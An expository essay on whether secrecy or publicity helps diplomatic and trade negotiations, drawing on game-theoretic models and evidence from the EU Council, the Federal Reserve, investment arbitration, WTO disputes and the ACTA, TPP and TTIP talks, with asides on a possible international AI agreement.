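Governments that distrust each other often rely on private messages, although audience costs also seem to imply that private promises are worthless. If nobody at home hears a leader make a promise, nobody will punish her for breaking it, and she can deny making it. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing by sending it and a dishonest speaker could send it just as easily.

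States' threats can be credible even when making them requires no sacrifice. One explanation is that states expect to negotiate again. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites the political scientist Anne Sartori's argument that states need to protect their reputation as bargainers, which makes their threats more credible. *Costly Concealment* (2022) questions whether friendly talk requires no sacrifice. A hostile government has to keep up a cooperative front while secretly planning something else, which is a burden, so the mere absence of hostility can be reassuring.

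Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, accepted that private threats are less credible but showed that they can work as well as public ones, because the side that gives way also has an audience. Suppose A threatens to cut off B's supply of advanced chips unless B admits inspectors. B's leader rates the harm to himself from losing the chips at 60, from admitting the inspectors at 30, and from being seen to surrender at another 35. He would defy a public threat even if he were certain that A meant it, because giving in would do him more harm (65) than losing the chips. If the threat were private, his voters would still see the inspectors arrive, but he could present them as his own idea. The harm from giving in would then be only 30, so he would give in if he thought it more than 50% likely that A meant the threat.

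It is harder to explain why anyone would believe a private concession than a private threat, since the speaker has an incentive to promise more than she'll deliver. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, argued that a private concession becomes believable when it is dangerous to the person making it. A leader who faces strong opposition at home and secretly reassures an enemy takes a risk, because the enemy can reveal what she said. Yarhi-Milo calls this "autonomous risk", since the leader can't control it once she has spoken. Her cases are Richard Nixon's private assurances to China's leaders in 1972 and the secret talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the Oslo accord of 1993. Kennedy's secret concession over missiles in 1962 carried a similar danger.

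What Nixon told the Chinese differed from what he told Americans, so exposure was a real threat. According to the historian Nancy Bernkopf Tucker, he and Henry Kissinger pursued the opening to Beijing in secret with very few staff, and Nixon knew he had to appear concerned about Taiwan to placate groups at home.

This way of making a promise believable has limits. A leader with no serious opposition has little to fear from exposure, so her private promises should be harder to trust. The risk also falls on the leader rather than her country, so once she leaves office, her successor may have little to fear from disclosure and little reason to keep an unpublished promise. An AI agreement that depended on such a promise could be deep but not durable.

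The evidence is mixed on whether people find private messages more credible than public ones. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, cite Katagiri and Min's analysis of Berlin Crisis documents, which found that political elites often believed private statements more than public ones. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* reports a survey experiment in which 1,203 Americans found both kinds of threat credible, but public ones slightly more so. The Berlin documents are probably the better guide to negotiations, because they record the views of people who had to act on the messages. But they come from a single crisis, and officials may have sent their most serious messages privately, in which case the messages were credible because of their content and not their secrecy.

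Privacy is also difficult to keep when leaders negotiate directly. Eric Min warned that direct talks between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un might be unwise because, if leaders meet before lower-level officials have privately worked through the issues, their talks are less likely to be truly private and they are more likely to posture.

Leaks can make a private channel much riskier. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov modelled two groups that meet repeatedly, each unsure whether the other is irredeemably hostile. A member of one group can make a sacrifice to send the other a private reassurance. Messages that stay private make conflict less likely to start but don't affect how long it lasts. If there is even a small chance of a leak, one leaked success can lead to permanent peace and one leaked failure to permanent distrust. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore prefer public pledges if audiences will forgive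 the other side after a single visible success, and back channels if they won't. Because sending a message requires a sacrifice, the results support serious private gestures more than private talk.

### Paying for a public show of support

Private talks can also hide what a leader gave up for something that everyone can see. Malis and Smith (2021), in *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy*, studied leaders who make concessions in return for a diplomatic visit. In 2016 Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, wanted a meeting with President Obama, and American officials asked him to release political prisoners. He freed two, which got him a meeting with the vice president, and a month later he imprisoned two other activists.

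A visit helps a leader because it suggests that a foreign government expects her to stay in office, which discourages challengers at home. In the model, the chance that a challenger tries to oust her equals his estimate of the chance that he would succeed. If his estimate is one half, her risk of losing office is ½ × ½, or 25%. Now suppose she openly offers a concession in exchange for a visit. His estimate falls to one third if the visit happens and rises to two thirds if it doesn't. If the two outcomes are equally likely, her risk averages (1/9 + 4/9) ÷ 2, or about 28%. She would be offering a concession only to increase her risk, so she never makes the offer in open talks.

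When talks are secret, the challenger can't tell whether an offer was made. If he thinks the foreign government probably wanted something from the incumbent, he'll take the absence of a visit as a sign that it thinks she is weak. She then has to make concessions to get a visit and avoid looking weak, and can end up worse off than if no foreign government had any interest in her. Malis and Smith call this a "diplomatic resource curse". Unlike the foreign leader, the incumbent gains from secrecy only when a deal already seemed unlikely, because she can then turn down bad terms without arousing suspicion.

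A president who wanted to announce an AI accord beside a rival could be in the same position. In the model, the leader bears all the harm from the concession. But a president might concede by accepting weaker inspections, which would hurt her public more than her, so she would be even more willing to concede than the leader in the model.

Publishing the terms protects the leader as well as her public. If the challenger will never learn what she conceded, she is tempted to offer a little more, since a larger concession makes the visit likelier without making it look less impressive. But he can guess that she'll do this, so he assumes she conceded a great deal. In the extreme case, she concedes so much that the foreign leader would come however weak he thought her, and the challenger learns nothing from the visit. The more likely the concession is to become public, the less she concedes. She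 should therefore want to negotiate in private but publish all her concessions.

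## What happens when doors are opened or closed in practice?

The models above differ on whether an audience makes bargaining better or worse, so it would help to know what happened when real negotiations were opened or closed to observers. The history of famous negotiations is a poor guide to this.

### Why famous cases mislead

In 2011 President Obama and House Speaker John Boehner tried to agree in private on a "grand bargain" over taxes, benefits and the deficit. Details leaked, both sides worried about what their supporters would think of the concessions, and the talks failed. *Closed-Door Compromise*, an article published by the Social Science Research Council, treats the leaks as the cause. That may be right, but people who want talks to fail have a reason to leak, and people also leak when talks are already going badly. If the two men had failed to agree and told nobody, we wouldn't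 know the talks had happened.

Negotiators tend to choose secrecy for hard subjects, which makes it look worse than it is, but secret talks that fail often stay unknown, which has the opposite effect.

Even a complete list of negotiations can make secrecy look harmful when it helps, if governments use it mostly for hard subjects. Suppose governments hold 200 negotiations, half on easy subjects and half on hard ones. Open talks succeed 80% of the time on easy subjects and 20% of the time on hard ones, and secrecy raises each rate by ten percentage points. Governments hold secret talks on 80 of the hard subjects and 10 of the easy ones. Those talks produce 24 deals on hard subjects and 9 on easy ones, or 33 out of 90, a success rate of 37%. The open talks produce 4 deals on hard subjects and 72 on easy ones, or 76 out of 110, a success rate of 69%.

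No researcher would have the full list, though. If outsiders hear about all 33 closed talks that produced a deal but only 11 of the 57 that failed, closed talks seem to succeed 33 times out of 44, or 75% of the time. Secrecy then looks better than openness only because most of the failed closed talks are missing from the count.

Better evidence comes from places where openness changed for reasons unrelated to the subject, where researchers assigned it at random, or where outsiders can at least count the secret cases.

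### Who chooses secrecy?

Investors who think a foreign government has wrongly damaged their business can often bring a claim at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank. ICSID names the parties to every dispute it registers, so outsiders can count the cases even when the outcome is secret. *Predictability Versus Flexibility* (Hafner-Burton, Steinert-Threlkeld and Victor, 2016) examined 246 cases that ended between 1972 and early 2012. In about two-fifths of them, no official public record shows whether the government was liable or what the parties settled for.

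Either side can impose this secrecy alone by refusing to let ICSID publish the arbitrators' award. Each side usually decides whether to refuse at the first meeting with the arbitrators, before anyone knows who will win. The parties can also settle and keep the terms secret. Settlements made up 64% of the secret cases, and the full terms of only 6% of those settlements became public. A later article, *Against Secrecy* (Hafner-Burton, Puig and Victor, 2017), reports that settlements made up three-quarters of undisclosed outcomes.

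Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that parties want secrecy most when they have to go on working together. If a government seizes a foreign bank, the investment is over and the owner only wants compensation. But an investor in a power plant may have 15 or 20 years left to run it. To keep the plant going, the investor may have to accept lower electricity prices, and it doesn't want other countries to demand the same. The government, in turn, may have to compensate a company it has attacked in public.

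They also expected secrecy from governments that had already lost in public and feared losing again, and from parties with something to hide. Siemens won an award against Argentina but had to abandon it after public scrutiny revealed that the company had obtained its Argentine contracts through corruption. Negotiators who defend secrecy would cite the power plant and critics would cite Siemens, but an outsider who knows only that a case is secret can't tell which kind it is.

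Starting in 2001, several governments and ICSID itself changed their rules to encourage disclosure. Hafner-Burton and colleagues found no statistical evidence that these reforms had changed the incentives for secrecy. Encouraging disclosure may not achieve much when either party can still insist on secrecy.

ICSID registers every case, so the count includes failed and embarrassing disputes. The study explains who chooses secrecy, but it can't show how secrecy affects the terms, because nobody can compare published settlements with hidden ones. It does find that secrecy leaves the law less clear for everyone else. Investment law is vague, and later arbitrators could use earlier awards to settle what it means, but informal precedents have developed more slowly than at the World Trade Organization because so many awards are secret. An AI agreement that required "appropriate" safeguards would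 have the same problem if its parties settled their disputes in private.

### Ministers who moved to the lunch table

The Council of the European Union, in which national ministers negotiate laws, opened up gradually and kept records as it did so. Until the late 1990s, the public couldn't see its agendas, minutes or voting results. The Guardian sued for access to documents and won. The Council had argued that ministers often have to abandon their instructions from home to reach agreement, and that they couldn't do this if the minutes might become public. New rules in 2001 made public access to documents the norm, and since 2009 anyone has been able to watch live video of ministers debating legislation.

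In 2004 Stasavage applied his warning about posturing to the Council. Anecdotal evidence also suggested that governments were moving sensitive discussions to their ambassadors and to lower-level working groups. *Negotiating with your mouth full* counts meals to test more systematically whether talks moved.

Working lunches are a good way to keep talks private. Each country normally sends at least five people to a Council meeting but only one to lunch, usually the minister, and nobody at lunch takes minutes or circulates papers. For an early draft of the study, the political scientist Mareike Kleine searched the agendas, minutes and press releases of 2,270 meetings between 1990 and 2018 for the words "breakfast", "lunch" and "dinner". She found 790 meals that included most of the Council's members. The number of meetings stayed at about 39 every half-year, but the share with a meal rose substantially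 around 1995, 2000 and 2005. The 1995 and 2005 increases came when new countries joined and made meetings more crowded, and the 2000 increase came at about the time of the 2001 rules.

Ministers discussed substantive issues at these meals. Foreign ministers mostly discussed subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and finance ministers discussed trade, taxation and the general state of the economy. In 2013 the chair interrupted a public session on farm policy for lunch. When the session resumed, the chair announced that ministers had reached a compromise and summarized it without revealing who had conceded what. Although the meeting was broadcast live, the public saw only the deal, as it would have if the meeting had been closed.

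The evidence that openness caused this has some weaknesses. The count depends on what officials chose to write down, and they had less reason to record lunches when whole meetings were secret, because it hardly mattered whether ministers talked before lunch or during it. A news agency reported a few more lunches in the 1990s than the official documents show, although officials told Kleine that their reporting habits hadn't changed. Ministers might also want to talk in a smaller group when meetings get crowded, even if the public can't watch. And the most dramatic change, live video in 2009, doesn't match any of the three increases. The number of meals fell around 2013.

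The published version, which covers 1990 to 2019, finds that informal breaks became more common as transparency rules grew stronger, and that they were related to Euroscepticism at home. The draft had reported only a weak association with domestic conflict, which Kleine took as a sign that ministers weren't mainly trying to escape accountability. The published result makes that charitable interpretation harder to defend, because ministers who take more informal breaks when voters at home are more Eurosceptic are probably avoiding those voters' scrutiny, whether or not they reach better deals as a result.

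Kleine and Huntington (2024) wrote in *How lunch breaks reduce transparency and help EU leaders reach agreement* that the lunches help the Council reach agreements. The officials whom Kleine interviewed agreed, and said that informal talks had kept the Council working after its formal meetings turned into a series of prepared statements. During the pandemic, when ministers met by video and couldn't eat together, they left more of the work to their ambassadors, who still met in person. But a count of meals can't show whether the Council would have reached fewer agreements without the lunches, and officials who attend them are likely to think well of them.

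Publicity can also make agreement easier. LSE's *The trade-off between transparency and efficiency in EU decision-making* points out that the country chairing the Council can sometimes use public scrutiny to force governments to drop purely selfish arguments. The philosopher Jon Elster called this the "civilising force of hypocrisy". A minister who can't say in public that a rule would hurt one favoured national company has to find a reason that others might accept, or give way. The article also accepts that publicity probably makes it harder for negotiators to change their positions.

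### Would politicians turn up to a private meeting?

The evidence about meals shows where talks went, but not whether privacy led to agreement. Sarah Anderson, Daniel Butler and Laurel Harbridge-Yong studied that question in an experiment described in the SSRC article. They rented a booth at the 2017 National Conference of State Legislatures in the United States and recruited 208 legislators and 141 staff members, who answered questions on a tablet.

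Each participant read about a dispute over spending in an area they cared about. Legislators from one party had invited a legislator from the other to work out a compromise, and the press was paying close attention. In one version, the local paper would attend the meeting and report every proposal and counter-proposal. In the other, the meeting was closed and the paper would report only the outcome. Participants then estimated how likely a legislator was to attend and, if the meeting took place, how likely the two sides were to reach a compromise both would support.

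Legislators thought a compromise was more likely in the private meeting, as the posturing models predict. But they thought politicians were less likely to attend it, perhaps because voters distrust representatives who seem secretive. A deal depends on both meeting and agreeing, so privacy could make one more or less likely overall. As an invented example, suppose politicians would attend 80% of public meetings and reach a deal at half of those, for an overall rate of 40%. If they would attend only 65% of private meetings and reach a deal at 60% of those, the overall rate would be 39%, because the lower attendance would cancel out the benefit of privacy.

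The private meeting in this experiment was closed, but its existence was known. A secret back channel would spare participants the embarrassment of attending, at least until someone found out. This might explain why governments sometimes hide the whole negotiation when they could simply close the doors.

The experiment measured expectations, so it can't show what these legislators would do with a real budget and a real opponent. They also chose to stop at the booth, so they may be unusually interested in compromise. But they knew what it is like to face voters after making a concession. The same researchers have found that nearly a quarter of state legislators vote against compromises that would move policy towards their own position, and that those who fear punishment from voters are more likely to do so. Agranov and Tergiman's laboratory experiment has the opposite weakness, because its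 subjects had real money at stake but no voters to face.

### What the Federal Reserve's members said when they thought nobody would read it

Closed meetings are hard to study because outsiders have no record of them. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, is a rare exception. Its 19 members are the seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same for all future meetings.

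Researchers can compare what members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee said when they thought their words were private with what they said once they knew the public would read them. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, had told Congress that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

He was partly right. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman after 1993. Their 2004 working paper reports a change in what members said about both the current interest rate and the likely direction of future policy.

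*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) gives the raw numbers, using Meade's data on voting members to compare 32 meetings before 1993 with 32 after.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Governors who voiced dissent | 17 | 5 |
| Regional presidents who voiced dissent | 31 | 22 |
| Governors who voted against | 16 | 2 |
| Regional presidents who voted against | 19 | 11 |

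Interest-rate decisions don't seem to have become easier. The committee changed its rate ten times in the later period, compared with five in the earlier one. The governors' dissent fell much more steeply than the presidents', and Swank and colleagues think this is because the governors could argue elsewhere. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described how the governors met Greenspan the day before the committee's meeting and had a serious exchange of ideas, without the regional presidents. On this account, the argument moved to a separate meeting, much as it did in Brussels.

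The evidence for this move is weaker than the evidence from Brussels. Meyer joined three years after the change, so he couldn't compare the governors' meetings with what happened before it. The Clinton administration was also appointing new governors in those years, who may simply have agreed with Greenspan more often. The presidents, who had less opportunity for such meetings, also dissented less.

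Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, asked whether publication also did any good. They expected members who want to look competent to prepare more carefully (discipline), but also to avoid standing out in case they turn out to be wrong (conformity). To separate these effects, the researchers used software that sorts text into topics and analysed the economic and policy discussions separately. Members prepare for the economic discussion for weeks, whereas in the policy discussion Greenspan spoke first and the others had to react.

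In the policy discussion, the average member used 30% more words after 1993 but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members were reading prepared remarks instead of debating. These averages may exaggerate the change, because staff began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993 and might have removed some short interjections.

The main test therefore compares newcomers, who have a reputation to build, with veterans. Any shift in the economy or the editing should affect both groups about equally. The researchers followed the 19 people who were on the committee in late 1993, from four years before the change to four years after, and estimated how differently a newcomer and a colleague with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve responded to it.

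- **In the economic discussion**, newcomers cited more numbers than veterans did after the change, by about half of the average before it, and they raised a wider range of topics.
- **In the policy discussion**, newcomers cut their statements by about a third and their questions by about half, relative to veterans. They kept to fewer topics and were slightly less likely to dissent.

Publication made inexperienced members better prepared but also more timid. To see which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's topics came up in what colleagues said later. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, especially over Greenspan, so discipline seems to have mattered at least as much as conformity. However, a member can influence what colleagues talk about without improving the interest rate they choose. The result on dissent is also fragile. When Hansen and colleagues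 compared newcomers and veterans using Meade and Stasavage's own measure of dissent, the effect had the expected sign but was not statistically significant.

A newer study of the same change, reported in Central Banking's *Career concerns can lead to better FOMC voting*, found that members' wish to appear competent can distort their votes but can also improve them.

Members changed how they talked even though nobody would read their words for five years. Prat may still be right that negotiators should publish their drafts once the consequences are visible, but promising to publish them later would probably affect the talks from the first day.

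### Publicity for some delegates and not others

The Federal Reserve changed its rules for everyone at once. Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran made a cleaner comparison in Vietnam's National Assembly, in a field experiment published in 2012. They randomly chose which delegates would face extra scrutiny. An online newspaper published profiles of what those delegates had said and done in the assembly, but did not profile the others.

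On average, the profiles made no clear difference to how delegates behaved. But in provinces where more people used the internet, and so could read the profiles, the profiled delegates took less part in debate and were less likely to be re-elected. Delegates were chosen at random, which gives this study the strongest design of any here. But its setting is the least like a negotiation between democracies, because a Vietnamese delegate has more to fear from party leaders than from voters. The experiment suggests that publicity can discourage people from speaking when powerful members of their audience dislike criticism.

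### Which results apply to treaties?

The studies of EU ministers, state legislators and investment disputes are the relevant ones for the bargaining itself. Ministers and legislators, like treaty negotiators, bargain for people with opposing interests and answer to them afterwards. Parties to an investment dispute also bargain over real losses, and a government facing a foreign company is in a similar position to one negotiating with an AI developer.

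The Federal Reserve and Vietnamese studies concern debate inside a single body. FOMC members cannot walk away and settle for what they would get without an agreement, and they mostly want the same thing. Publicity made the representatives in Stasavage's model tougher, but it made newcomers at the Federal Reserve more agreeable, probably because an official whose competence is in doubt is safer agreeing with Greenspan. The fall in dissent at the Federal Reserve is therefore not evidence for or against open treaty talks. The finding does apply to a panel of scientists that an AI treaty might set up to judge whether a model is dangerous. Publishing the panel's discussions could make its junior members prepare better and object less.

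None of these studies measured the depth, precision or durability of an agreed text, so the quality column in the table below mostly describes the quality of discussion.

| Setting | What was opened | Effect on agreement | Effect on quality | Where talks moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Council | Documents, votes and legislative debates, in stages | Officials say private lunches help; no direct measure | Formal meetings became more scripted, according to officials | To meals without minutes |
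| US state legislators | An imagined meeting, open or closed to the press | Compromise seemed less likely in public, but attendance more likely | Not measured | Not measured |
| Investment arbitration | Awards, through reforms that left parties a choice | Not measured | Unknown, because secret terms stay hidden | No clear move; most hidden outcomes are settlements |
| US Federal Reserve | Full transcripts, after five years | Less open dissent | Better preparation, less debate | Perhaps to governors' earlier meetings |
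| Vietnam's assembly | Online profiles of randomly chosen delegates | Not measured | Less participation where internet use was high | Not measured |

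## What did secrecy do to trade agreements?

Trade talks provide some of the evidence about agreements' content that the studies above lack, because governments publish the finished agreements, drafts sometimes leak, and customs statistics later show who gained.

### How a trade round works

A trade round is a long negotiation in which many governments cut their tariffs (taxes on imports) together. The early rounds took place under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO). *Multilateral Trade Bargaining* (Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu, 2015) used declassified records to reconstruct the four stages of the round held at Torquay, England, in 1950 and 1951.

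1. Each government sent out a list of the tariff cuts it wanted, and all the participating governments could read it.
2. When the talks opened, each government told the others what it would give them in return.
3. Governments bargained in pairs, product by product. Only the two governments in a pair knew what they were offering each other.
4. Once a pair had agreed or given up, everyone learned the details and could adjust their own deals. Under GATT's most-favoured-nation rule, any cut then applied to imports from every member.

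Each pair therefore hid its offers from the other governments at the conference as well as from the public. The participants started 588 of these paired negotiations. The United States took part in 24 and reached agreement in 15.

Each pair's negotiations still depended on the others'. When the American talks with Britain broke down midway, the US became more likely to include the goods from those talks in new offers to other countries. Meanwhile, those countries were withdrawing offers they had made to the US. Bagwell and colleagues conclude that these countries had been counting on benefits from a US-British deal. Anyone who saw only one pair's offers would have misjudged what each side was getting.

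The WTO has more than 160 members and decides by consensus, so it can't rely only on talks between pairs of members. For hard subjects, the director-general or a conference chair calls 20 to 40 delegations into a "green room" meeting. The WTO says members find it "virtually impossible" to change their positions voluntarily in front of the full membership. It also admits that some delegations used to feel that others were striking compromises behind their backs. Coalitions of countries now send coordinators, who report back to them.

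Reporting back does little good if it happens too late. Third World Network, a group critical of the WTO, reported that on the last night of the June 2022 ministerial conference, small groups bargained until about 4 a.m., when the organisers called in the full membership. It said that meeting and the closing ceremony together took no more than an hour, and no delegation spoke at either.

The members then accept or reject the results as a package. The WTO's *The Doha Round in brief* states the rule as "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". Governments introduced this "single undertaking" in the Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, and kept it for the Doha Round, launched in 2001. According to the WTO's *Modalities, formulas and modes*, analysts and some negotiators began to question the rule after more than a decade of slow progress in the Doha Round. Private meetings and package deals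 evidently don't guarantee an agreement.

### Why each concession looks like a loss

A tariff swap between two countries shows why negotiators want the public to see the whole deal before the individual concessions. Suppose country A imports cars and exports wheat, and country B does the reverse. If A buys a large share of the world's cars, its tariff lowers the price foreign carmakers receive, so foreigners pay part of the tax. If A cuts the tariff without getting a cut from B in return, it gives up this advantage and angers its own carmakers.

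A third country, C, also sells cars to A and buys wheat. It gains when A cuts its car tariff. It loses when B cuts its wheat tariff, because B then buys more wheat and the price goes up. The table gives invented values for each government.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cuts its car tariff | −4 | +7 | +3 |
| B cuts its wheat tariff | +7 | −4 | −3 |
| Both cut, for all suppliers | +3 | +3 | 0 |
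| Both cut, but A's cut covers only the kind of car B makes | +4 | +4 | −3 |

Both A and B gain from the full swap. But if A makes the first offer in public, its carmakers and their allies see a loss of 4, and its negotiator can't point to the gain of 7 because B hasn't agreed to anything yet. B's negotiator would have the same problem if B went first. With dozens of products and countries, opponents could attack many such losses before anyone could add up the total.

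The zero for C in the third row comes from Bagwell and colleagues' theory. If two countries' tariff cuts balance, so that each one's imports and exports grow by the same amount, world prices don't change. If the cuts also apply to all suppliers, countries outside the deal neither gain nor lose, so secret bargaining would do them no harm.

The fourth row shows why this protection can fail. A and B both do better if A writes its cut so narrowly that only B's cars qualify. A exposes its carmakers to less competition, B doesn't have to share the new sales, and C pays more for wheat with nothing in return. The most-favoured-nation rule forbids this favouritism, but C can't object to the terms if it hasn't seen them.

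Japan did something similar when the US pressed it to open its beef market. It created a special category for beef that only the US exported and cut trade barriers for that category alone. An AI agreement could do the same with a computing-power threshold that in practice covered only one country's models.

### What private settlements cost the countries outside

In *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, the political scientists Jeffrey Kucik and Krzysztof Pelc looked for such deals in WTO disputes. A government that thinks another is breaking WTO rules must first consult it in private. If they settle at that stage, they may reveal very little. Hungary and Croatia reported one settlement in a single sentence. If they don't settle, a panel can publish a ruling hundreds of pages long, from which every member can learn what the dispute was about. Settlement notices averaged nine pages when governments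 settled before a ruling and 28 when they settled afterwards.

Kucik and Pelc couldn't read the hidden terms, so they measured trade instead. For 242 disputes over goods from 1995 to 2011, they tracked the losing or conceding country's imports of the disputed products for five years after each dispute ended. They compared imports from the complaining country with imports from other members, controlling for the size of each economy, earlier trade in the same products, and anything specific to a dispute that affected all the importing country's trading partners equally.

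The model predicts annual imports after a private settlement of about $750,000 from a complaining country and $484,000 from a country that took no part. That is 55% more, although the article's text gives the advantage as 68%. After a public ruling, the complaining country's advantage was only about 4%, indistinguishable from zero. Excluding the US and the EU as complainants didn't change the result, so the power of the complaining countries doesn't fully explain it.

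Kucik and Pelc's result is the most direct evidence that secrecy changes whom a trade deal favours, but it is weaker than it first looks. One advantage is statistically significant and the other isn't, but that doesn't prove they differ. Going by the published standard errors, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Governments also choose which disputes to settle. If disputes that mainly concern two countries were more likely to settle early, that could have explained the result, but Kucik and Pelc found that they weren't.

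*Measuring the Cost of Privacy* also reports that countries outside a dispute sold an average of $1.67 million a year to the defendant after a settlement and $2.95 million after a ruling. Governments may be more willing to litigate over larger markets, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of privacy. In 2022, Parsons and colleagues reran the paper's original data and code and, according to a replication record, reproduced most but not all of the seven claims they checked.

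The WTO lets other members with an interest in a dispute sit in on the consultations as "third parties". Earlier research found that their presence cuts the odds of a settlement by more than half, and that five third parties make a settlement almost impossible. But Kucik and Pelc found that when the two sides did settle with third parties present, countries that took no part in the talks sold more to the defendant. The estimated effect of one third party, from $1.9 million a year to over $3.5 million, is suspiciously large. Governments may join the disputes in which everyone has most to gain, which Kucik and Pelc only partly ruled out.

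Still, the pattern fits the tariff swap. Including a third government in the negotiations makes it harder for the other two to agree, partly because it stops them from making a deal at its expense.

### Three agreements and how much outsiders saw

Three large negotiations of the 2000s and 2010s differed in what they disclosed.

| | What outsiders saw during the talks | What became of the text |
|---|---|---|
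| Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) | Nothing official for two years, then drafts and several leaks | Softer by the end; the European Parliament rejected it |
| Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) | Leaks, and private access for approved advisers | Strong drug protection, which the other members suspended when the US left |
| Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) | The EU's proposals from 2015, but not the American ones | Never finished |

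#### ACTA

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was a treaty on enforcing copyright, trademarks and other intellectual property. The US, Japan, the EU and a handful of others negotiated it outside the WTO. They didn't invite Argentina, Brazil, China or India, which wanted looser rules (Kaminski 2011, *An Overview and the Evolution of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA)*). Official talks began in 2008. A draft leaked in March 2010, and the governments published one themselves that April.

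The text then became milder. *ACTA Draft Text Released* (Geist, 2010) reports that the first official draft left out an American footnote that had presented "three strikes" as a model policy. Under that policy, internet providers cut off customers after repeated accusations of copying. By August the US had stopped demanding that internet providers be liable for what their customers copied. The December version also had a narrower definition of criminal copying and no rules on taking down websites' material. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, thought most of the late changes made the text "far less problematic".

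The US also faced objections from other governments during the talks. Geist's *ACTA Text Leaks* (2010) shows the EU trying to delete an American clause on breaking digital locks, while Canada reserved its position on the entire internet chapter. Opening demands usually shrink in bargaining, so the US might have made the same concessions even if the text had never leaked. The three-strikes footnote is better evidence that exposure mattered, because it disappeared from the version the governments were about to publish.

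Some of the softening also made the treaty less precise. The April draft encouraged internet providers and copyright owners to work together. The December draft asked governments to promote "cooperative efforts within the business community", which Kaminski called a euphemism for the same thing. A critic reading only the final text would have struggled to tell what it required.

The European Parliament rejected ACTA on 4 July 2012 by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. According to the Parliament's press release, David Martin, the member responsible for advising it on the treaty, had recommended rejection because he found the treaty too vague and open to misinterpretation. Jasserand (2012), in *European Parliament*, reports that five committees had already opposed it and more than two million people had signed a petition. DW's *ACTA axed by EU parliament* (2012) reports that 22 of the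 EU's 27 governments had agreed to the treaty.

The ACTA negotiators had found a text that governments could accept, but they badly misjudged what the European Parliament would ratify. The Parliament could not amend the treaty, as Scoop's *European Parliament Rejects ACTA* (2012) explains, so members who disliked only a few clauses had to accept them or vote down the whole text. But drafts had been public for two years by the time it voted. The early secrecy may have made people suspicious, and many of them also disliked what they read.

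#### The TPP

The twelve TPP countries, led by the US and Japan, released their text in November 2015, a month after finishing it. Some of its most disputed terms concerned biologics, which are drugs made using living cells. American law gives the maker of a new biologic 12 years before a cheaper version can win approval, and US negotiators wanted a similar period in the TPP. The final text required eight years, or five years with other measures meant to have a comparable effect. It also required governments to extend patents to make up for unreasonable delays by their officials.

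These terms were generous to drug companies, since the WTO's rules set no fixed period for protecting test data, but the industry had wanted more. Other governments had to pay for expensive medicines and pushed back, which secrecy did not prevent. So an industry that has captured one party to a closed negotiation may still not get everything it asks for.

President Trump withdrew the US from the agreement in January 2017. The remaining 11 countries kept most of it but suspended 22 provisions, about half of them on intellectual property, including the rules on biologics and patent extensions. This suggests they had accepted those rules in exchange for access to the American market. Negotiators say they need privacy to make this kind of trade across issues. Such a trade can be fragile, as this one was, because the concession lasted only as long as the US stayed in the agreement.

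#### TTIP

The US and the EU began negotiating TTIP in 2013. From January 2015, the European Commission published many of its proposed legal texts. The US didn't publish its own, and the joint drafts stayed secret until Greenpeace leaked some of them in May 2016. The talks stopped after that year's American election, and in 2019 EU governments declared their negotiating instructions obsolete.

Publishing proposals could have made it harder for the EU to retreat from them, but the order of events is evidence against the idea that openness sank TTIP. The biggest quarrel was over special tribunals in which foreign investors could sue governments. A public consultation on them drew almost 150,000 replies in 2014, before the Commission started publishing its texts, and it started publishing partly in response to the opposition. The two sides were also far apart on two long-standing issues, farm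 goods and letting foreign firms bid for government contracts.

Negotiators finished most of the EU's agreement with Canada in secret and published the text in 2014. It still met the same opposition over investor tribunals as TTIP, and it nearly collapsed in October 2016 when the Belgian region of Wallonia refused its consent. Later the EU published its opening proposals to New Zealand and still reached a deal in 2022. Two successes and a failure are too few to settle the question, but a hard subject and a change of president explain TTIP's end at least as well as openness does.

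The EU was also only partly open during the TTIP negotiations. It published what it was asking for but not what it would settle for, so the negotiations don't show what happens when a negotiator's fallback positions become public.

### Who gets to read the drafts?

US law sets up trade advisory committees whose members can see and comment on American proposals in confidence. Many members come from industry. Public Knowledge complained that owners of intellectual property could influence the terms through their committee while the public couldn't comment on them. Environmental groups and trade unions had seats on other committees, but nobody represented the public interest on intellectual property, according to Quartz's *How US trade negotiators are secretly changing intellectual property law*.

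Kaminski (2014), in *The Capture of International Intellectual Property Law Through the U.S. Trade Regime*, argues that this arrangement lets industry capture the Office of the US Trade Representative, which negotiates for the US. US law normally requires official advisory committees to be open and to have a balanced membership. Congress exempted the trade committees from most of these requirements (Intellectual Property Watch, *Capture, Sunlight, And The TPP Leak*, 2013), so the negotiators hear mainly from industry.

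On her account, the effect comes from how American negotiators paraphrase American law. They are supposed to export that law, but they restate it instead of copying the statute, and their versions tend to omit the limits that protect users. According to Intellectual Property Watch, some of the omissions match requests in the committee's published reports.

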